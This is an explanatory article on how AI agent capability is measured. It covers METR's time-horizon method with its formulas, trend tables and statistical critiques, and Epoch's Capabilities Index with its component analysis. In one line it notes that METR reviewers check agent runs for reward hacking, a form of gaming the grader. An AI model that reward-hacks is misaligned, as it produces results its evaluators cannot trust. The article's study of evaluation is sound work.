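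The mistakes supplied in a static test also usually come from other models, whereas an agent has to recover from its own, which self-conditioning can make harder. Mistakes have smaller consequences in a static test too. A model that overlooks a wrong refund in a log loses one mark, while an agent that issues one must then handle a changed account and perhaps an angry customer. Good results on static tests therefore show that a model has some of the skills an agent needs, but not whether it will use them at the right moment.

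Some tests fall between static benchmarks and full agentic tasks. ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, asks an agent to find the cause of a computer-system failure from saved alerts and logs. The agent chooses what to read, but it cannot try a repair or make the failure worse. Another approach keeps the live environment but removes one demand. *τ²-Bench* has a mode with no customer, in which the agent controls all the tools. Comparing scores with and without the customer shows how much of the difficulty comes from communication and coordination, much as supplying the bank's documents showed how much having to search for them lowered scores.

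## Measuring agents by the length of the task

A percentage score applies only to one set of tasks, so scores from different benchmarks, or even from successive versions of Terminal-Bench, do not form a single record of progress. METR's time horizon instead measures tasks by how long a person needs to complete them, which allows tasks of very different difficulty to be placed on one scale. The horizon is the task length at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%, according to a fitted curve.

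### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025. It starts with a set of tasks that a program can grade, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about one minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30.

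METR finds these times by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. If no successful attempt provides a usable time, METR uses an estimate by a researcher or another expert.

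A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of a newcomer's work, because the people METR times are new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows a project can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

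The agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's later procedure. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. Reviewers also check the runs for reward hacking.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the agent's successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so 16 variants of one task count only as much as four unrelated tasks.

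When t equals h, the expression inside the brackets is zero, and σ(0) is 50%, so the fitted value of h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Both h and t measure human working time, not how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Two agents could have the same time horizon even if one finishes a 12-hour task in one hour and the other needs 20 hours.

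### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in the first brackets is 1/4. The 80% horizon is one-eighth of the 50% horizon, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/8. Taking logarithms gives 1/β = ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5, so β is about 0.67.

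From the same numbers, the agent's expected odds of success on a 48-hour task are (12/48)^0.67, or about 0.40 to 1, which is a probability of 28%. On a one-hour task the probability is 84%.

This agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a "12-hour horizon" does not mark a boundary between reliable work and failure. The agent fails about one in six tasks that are far shorter than its horizon, and it completes more than a quarter of tasks four times as long as the horizon.

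The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which here would be 44 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at 99%. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

### The record since 2019

The table below combines figures from several METR publications. The figure for GPT-2 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and those for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228.

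| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Not listed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
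| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | Beyond 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement | Not listed |

The estimates depend on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's horizon at 110 minutes, and the estimate from the larger suite was 121. When METR changed suites, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate that correction. METR has also skipped several notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because its capacity is limited.

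METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days), or about 3.4-fold growth a year. An exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

Growth has since been faster. With the January 2026 suite, the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the recent speedup came from the new tasks, since the old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same two groups of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

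METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20, 2026, and covers public models and abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the suite now includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, it also reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also found that models still fall short of people on work that requires judgment.

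A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year. This agrees with the earlier figures. At that pace, a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 40 hours in mid-August, and OpenAI had released Astra by October. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of 2026, so Astra is already near the top of her range.

An earlier post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had also estimated growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but a doubling time is an average over many months, so a slowdown would take a while to appear in it.

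Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the original trend and estimated that the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in a little over seven months, in the first half of 2027. This projection may well be wrong, but it shows how much the date depends on the doubling time.

The record is better evidence of acceleration than of a single breakthrough. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the rise, and most improved on the previous leader by a factor of two or less. The clearest early exception was o3, which was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), though later models soon made it look like part of a faster trend.

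### Does an agent have a constant chance of failing?

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length, but does not explain why. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, in which every minute of human working time in a task carries the same chance that the agent will fail. This is the compounding formula for steps, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Success then decays in the way a radioactive material does, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

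success = 2^(−t/h)

The agent completes 50% of tasks as long as its horizon, 25% of tasks twice that length and 12.5% of tasks three times that length.

Setting success to 0.8 in this formula gives t = 0.32h. Because the formula has no separate slope, every agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, which can be tested against METR's data. METR's own curve allows any ratio because its slope can vary.

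The next table compares the two formulas for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, using the slope from the worked example.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve (β = 0.67) | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 28% | 6% |
| 120 hours | 18% | 0.1% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. In early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and the figures in the same note imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, a ratio of roughly ten. Agents fail more often on tasks that are short relative to their 50% horizon than they would if the chance of failure were constant throughout a task.

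Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and this alone can raise the ratio. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 2 hours, and the other half are easy for it, with a half-life of 32 hours, and both kinds follow Ord's formula exactly. Across the combined set, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 20 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks of about 6 hours. The ratio is 4.5, although it would be 3.1 for either kind alone, because the hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths and the easy ones raise it at long lengths.

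Real tasks are at least this uneven. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's estimated horizon at the time, 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would almost never produce this pattern.

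Failures on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect too. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes. When an agent fails one anyway, the fit can account for it only by making the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about ten to just over four.

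That result is a problem for the headline number, because a strictly better agent got a lower 50% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from one curve with only two parameters. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives an example in the other direction, in which improving on tasks that an agent rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon.

Errors in the human times further increase the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. If METR lists some two-hour tasks as 30-minute tasks and vice versa, success will seem to depend less on length than it does. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. This alone would reduce a ratio of ten to about six.

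A more flexible version of Ord's idea lets the chance of failure change as a task goes on. METR fitted such a curve, called a Weibull survival curve:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on, and a ratio of five corresponds to k of about 0.7. This chance can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. When tasks vary in difficulty, the agent fails most of the hard ones early, so the tasks it has not yet failed are mostly easy.

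METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and using each curve to predict the results on it. The Weibull curve did about as well as the standard one. Evidence from mathematics doesn't settle the choice either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both METR's curve and one that assumes a constant chance of failure to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

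Ord's model therefore does not fit METR's pooled results, at least if tasks of equal length are equally hard. It could still be right about individual tasks. To find out, researchers would need sets of tasks that differ only in length. Such sets are easy to build for adding numbers but hard for software engineering.

The choice between the formulas has practical consequences for both short and long tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant chance of failure implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's curve implies 44 seconds. A company deciding which jobs to leave unsupervised would plan very differently depending on which formula was right. The curves differ most on tasks of several days, but the suite METR used until mid-2026 had none longer than 30 hours.

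### Ten minutes is barely harder than three

The most detailed statistical criticism concerns the assumption behind METR's curve that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Under this assumption, each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from three minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours.

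Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks with this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, and α is a particular model's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 models share the same f.

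The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where the longest tasks were only slightly harder for models than the shortest. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger gain.

Their second version also gave each task its own hidden difficulty, which could differ from what its length predicted. This let them check whether human time is a sensible proxy for difficulty, and on the whole it is, except in the flat region. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model and had too little data for that.

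On the new suite, METR estimated a time horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Much of that increase was in the range where longer tasks are not much harder. The 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024 includes this increase, so it probably overstates how fast ability was growing.

The objection is weaker against the recent trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little under a year apart, and the horizon rose from one hour to 12, entirely above the flat region. That is a doubling about every 97 days. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time would be about 144 days, well below the original 207.

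Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their fit doesn't use release dates. They advise reading a time horizon alongside a plot of how human time converts into difficulty. They consider this especially important for suites with longer tasks, where another flat or steep stretch might appear. If difficulty levelled off between, say, 20 and 100 hours, horizons could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

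### How uncertain are the human times?

METR treats the length of each task as an exact number, although it usually comes from a few people's attempts or from an estimate. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take three.

Such errors do not cancel out. Some tasks are listed among the longest partly because someone overestimated them, and models that succeed on those tasks get horizons that are too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra random error to the human times, measuring how the estimated horizons changed, and projecting back to a dataset with no error. This suggested that the horizons of leading models should be about 30% lower, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping every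 task at eight hours had a smaller effect, lowering recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

Excluding failed attempts introduces an error in the opposite direction. In the 2025 data, only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer groups of tasks succeeded, and METR left the time spent on the others out of its task lengths. Slower people are presumably more likely to give up, so averaging only the successful times makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical participant.

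*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, found that accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. This would roughly offset METR's 30% reduction, but the corrections come from separate analyses and can't simply be multiplied together.

The reanalysis also accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

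The doubling time is more stable because it doesn't change when an error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. If every human time is twice as high as it should be, every horizon is also twice as high as it should be. On a logarithmic plot, all the points move up by the same distance and the slope of the line stays the same. Unusually easy tasks in METR's sample have a similar effect, since they raise the estimates for all models together. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

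An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, though the available data could not test this. If so, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons are growing faster than the plot suggests. If times were instead overestimated mainly for the longest tasks, horizons would be growing more slowly. The finding that the doubling time is robust therefore holds for many plausible errors, but not for these.

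### Too few long tasks

The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite rely on an expert's estimate of the time. The human times are therefore least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

Critics had raised a version of this problem about much shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had very few tasks between two and four hours long, and that many of them were cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on these contests, without making the model better at other work of that length. A developer could also lower its model's score by accident. The post suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all its tasks in this range because Anthropic had been cautious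 about teaching it to hack.

METR's larger suite partly addresses the criticism by adding 73 tasks and more than doubling the number of eight-hour tasks. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Most of the tasks are also private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

A handful of tasks can still move the result by hours. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks in which the agent must optimise a program or a model. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did especially well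 on similar tasks elsewhere. METR therefore interprets the drop as noise from a small sample.

The choice of curve matters less than the choice of tasks. METR tried about ten alternatives, including splines, rolling averages and a version in which every model has the same slope. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. The shared slope predicted unseen results best, which suggests that METR had too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one reader objected that there was too little data for any conclusion, because the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20. Another replied that many different curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce the exponential trend.

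Both comments have merit. With intervals this wide, we often can't tell which of two neighbouring models is better, but the growth from seconds to hours is far too large for any of these errors to explain. An error of a factor of 2.3 would amount to about 1.2 doublings, or four to five months at the current pace. Horizons have doubled about 14 times since GPT-2, based on the estimate for Opus 4.6.

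The longer tasks in the November 2026 suite should help with the newest models, but collecting human times for them is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. For a task that takes a working week, four attempts would take around 160 hours of skilled labour, and if people failed as often as they did on the longer tasks in 2025, only about two of the four would produce a usable time. A suite with 30 such tasks would need nearly 5,000 hours, about twice the total for the original paper. The hours needed would double each time the horizon doubles, which at the current rate takes less than four months.

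## Whether agentic skill is a separate ability

METR's time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, while scores on GPQA Diamond have barely moved. Models may have gained a skill that static benchmarks do not test, or the two measures may reflect the same improvement in different units. Three hypotheses cover the main possibilities:

1. General ability: one underlying ability drives all scores, so models rank in much the same order on static and agentic tests.
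2. Separate skill: agentic skill is partly its own ability, so two models can swap places, with one ahead on exam questions and the other ahead on long tasks with tools.
3. Different scales: one ability drives all scores, but some measures respond to it much more than others. Models rank alike, while agentic measures such as task length grow much faster than static scores.

The different-scales hypothesis adds a claim about units to the general-ability hypothesis, so agreement between rankings supports both. Only the separate-skill hypothesis predicts reversals. One reason to expect different scales is that small gains in step accuracy compound over long tasks.

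### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Much of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch cannot simply average them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to connect benchmarks through the models they share. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help to place all three benchmarks on one scale.

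The formula has the same S-shape as METR's curve:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

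A program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

The index assumes a single general ability because it gives each model only one value of C. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case" and that they made the assumption for simplicity. A model's ECI therefore can't be evidence for the general-ability hypothesis. How well the formula reproduces the scores, and which scores it gets wrong, can be.

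The formula also shows how the same improvement can look small on one test and large on another. On a hypothetical static benchmark with a difficulty of 135 and a slope of 0.15, a model that improves from 150 to 160 on the index would go from 90% to 98%. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The same ten-point improvement would then make the horizon about four times as long.

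Epoch fits all the data jointly, so adding a benchmark can change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch also switched to a new statistical method in November 2026, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. ECI values published on different dates may come from different fits, so they are not safe to compare.

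### Component analysis with four models

Principal component analysis is a method for finding patterns in a table of scores without assuming that there is only one pattern. The first component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of the variation that the first missed, and so on. If all the tests measured one ability perfectly, the first component would capture all of the variation.

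The scores below are invented. Models A and B came out in 2023, and C and D in 2026.

| Model | Exam questions (static) | Mathematics (static) | Software repair (agentic) | Computer use (agentic) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B (2023) | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C (2026) | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| D (2026) | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

The first component gives all four tests the same weight, so it amounts to the average score. It captures 94% of the variation, nearly all of which is the gap between old and new models. The second component gives the agentic tests positive weights and the static tests negative ones. It captures the remaining 6%, which separates B and D, the better agents, from A and C.

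Agentic skill could still be a separate ability even though the first component explains 94% of the variance. Within each year, the model that scores higher on both static tests scores lower on both agentic ones, so someone choosing between C and D in 2026 would care only about the remaining 6%.

### Do models rank alike?

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank models, from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for reversed ones. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15 by another count in the same analysis) and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a mathematics test was thus nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

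Release dates inflate these correlations, so they support a general ability less strongly than they appear to. In the invented table, the rank correlation between a static test and an agentic one is 0.6 across all four models but −1 within each year. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Epoch AI adds that this partly explains why METR's measure and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, correlate highly with other tests even though current models differ on them.

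Some correlations are also based on very few models, because Epoch required only five shared models per pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated rankings of five models reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median correlation over many pairs is more reliable than any single one, though the pairs reuse many of the same models and so share some of the same chance errors.

A more basic problem is that Epoch's four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) don't separate agentic tests from static ones, and a coding category can include both. The 0.68 figure shows that skill in one subject tends to accompany skill in another, but it is little evidence of whether models that answer questions well are also good at agentic tasks.

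### The component that looked like Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its largest weights were all positive and similar in size. GPQA Diamond, a static science test (weight 0.30), and SWE-bench Verified, an agentic coding test (0.23), both contributed substantially. This supports the general-ability hypothesis, though the same doubt about release dates applies.

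The second component was much smaller. To judge whether it was real, Epoch compared it with components from random data of the same shape, and found it only borderline significant. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
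| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Although the component appears to contrast agentic skill with vision and mathematics, Epoch named it "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

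If that explanation is right, Anthropic could raise agentic scores without raising mathematics scores to match, so the two must be at least partly separable in training. This supports a weak form of the separate-skill hypothesis. It does not show that agentic skill and mathematics naturally trade off against each other, because the component's negative weights may only reflect what else Anthropic chose to work on. If the company had put as much effort into video, VideoMME might have had a positive weight.

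SWE-bench Verified is agentic but missing from the list, so the component fits computer use and office work better than agentic tasks in general.

Missing data also makes the result less certain. Epoch included only models with at least eight scores and filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. This can make a model look more typical than it is, which probably strengthens the first component. It could also hide a model with unusual agentic ability if its agentic scores were missing.

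### Mathematics and software engineering

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math-ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

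Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra's Math-ECI of 170 was a record, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. If a single general ability determined all of these scores, only noise could have reversed the order.

A three-point difference between two models is weak evidence because it could be noise. An ECI table from Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9, or about three points either way. The subject versions of the ECI use fewer benchmarks (sometimes only two), so their intervals are likely to be wider.

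The same pattern in earlier models is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general ECI would predict, and worse in mathematics. Ho and colleagues noticed something similar in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A pattern that recurs this often in one company's models is unlikely to be due to chance. The mathematics gap may be closing, though, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within one point of their general ECI.

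These results show that models specialise by subject. It is harder to tell whether they also specialise in agentic work, because the software benchmarks differ from the mathematics ones in both subject and format. Other agentic tests don't show the same ranking. In tests of coding agents by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% lower cost. Astra also led Fable 5.1 by two points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 12 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Claude's advantage came from a general skill at using tools, it should have appeared on the science tasks too.

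Agentic skill may be several separate skills. On Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase, which tests long pieces of office work, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on quality of analysis but worse on presentation.

### Predicting time horizons from general capability

If agentic skill were largely separate, an index of general capability should predict time horizons poorly. Ho and colleagues tested this on models that METR had measured. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85).

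In the paper's original units, where GPT-5 scores 2.65 instead of 150, the line is:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The table shows this formula's results for five models alongside METR's estimates from its January 2026 suite, which appeared after the paper.

| Model | Capability (C) | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
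| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3.6 hours |

The predictions closely match the measurements, although some of these models may have been used to fit the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only Claude model in the table, is the furthest above its prediction, as one would expect from Claudiness. However, METR's confidence interval for the model starts at 32 minutes, so it includes the predicted 37.

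The line is the best evidence for the different-scales hypothesis, because it shows steady gains in C corresponding to exponential growth in the predicted horizon. Every gain of 0.19 in C doubles the predicted horizon, whether the model starts at a few minutes or a few hours. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 a year, which corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long each year.

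In Epoch's table, the index rose 12.5 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At five points per doubling, a horizon of 3.6 hours would have grown to about 20 hours. That is plausible, since METR had already estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at more than 16 hours. The check is rough because the five-point rule dates from the index's launch and Epoch has refitted the index since.

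Release dates also weaken this evidence. Capability and time horizon have both risen for years, so a model's release date alone would predict its time horizon fairly well. A better test would compare models released within a few months of each other, but METR has measured too few of them.

The index also contains agentic benchmarks, so part of its success could come from using agentic scores to predict an agentic measure. But GPQA Diamond, which is entirely static, also predicted the horizon well. Its R² was 0.75, above the median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, which is agentic, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. If agentic skill were a separate ability, we would expect an agentic test to predict it better than a science exam does. This result may be an accident of small samples, though, because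 few models had scores on both SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks. FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 is also uncertain, because it came from only about ten models.

Epoch lets users build their own versions of the index, so a researcher could remove every agentic benchmark and repeat the prediction. If the static index predicted nearly as well, circularity would no longer be a serious objection.

Even if the index predicted time horizons perfectly, whether agentic gains are "much faster" would depend partly on the units, because the logarithm of the time horizon rises about as steadily as the index. If a separate agentic skill were improving especially quickly, newer models' time horizons would increasingly exceed what their general capability predicts. The table shows little sign of this up to GPT-5, and nobody has yet published the same comparison for the models of late 2026.

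### Shared ability or shared training

Models could rank in the same order on every test without having one general ability. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Scores would then correlate much as children's height and vocabulary do because both increase with age. Both worlds produce a large first principal component of benchmark scores.

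If a developer neglected agentic skill, it would still improve in the deep world as models got better at reasoning, but in the contingent world it would stall until someone trained for it. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the money developers spend on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence. That spending doesn't settle the question, because it would also make sense if such training carried over well to other tasks.

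The timing of progress is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models improved about two to three times as fast as those without reasoning. The simultaneous speed-up in mathematics and agentic work suggests a common cause.

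That cause could be a general gain in reasoning or reinforcement learning, which developers applied to both mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers in each. Results on WeirdML fit the second explanation better. Progress there did not speed up, and recent training has not focused on its set-up, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

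Epoch proposes testing models on unusual tasks to see whether their scores still follow general capability. But outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know which tasks are unusual for it.

### Indexes with more than one axis

A more direct approach is to let each model have several abilities. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes SWE-bench Pro as more sensitive to agentic coding than to mathematics, but still somewhat sensitive to mathematics. An index with two axes can express this by giving each benchmark a weight for each ability:

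expected score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d)

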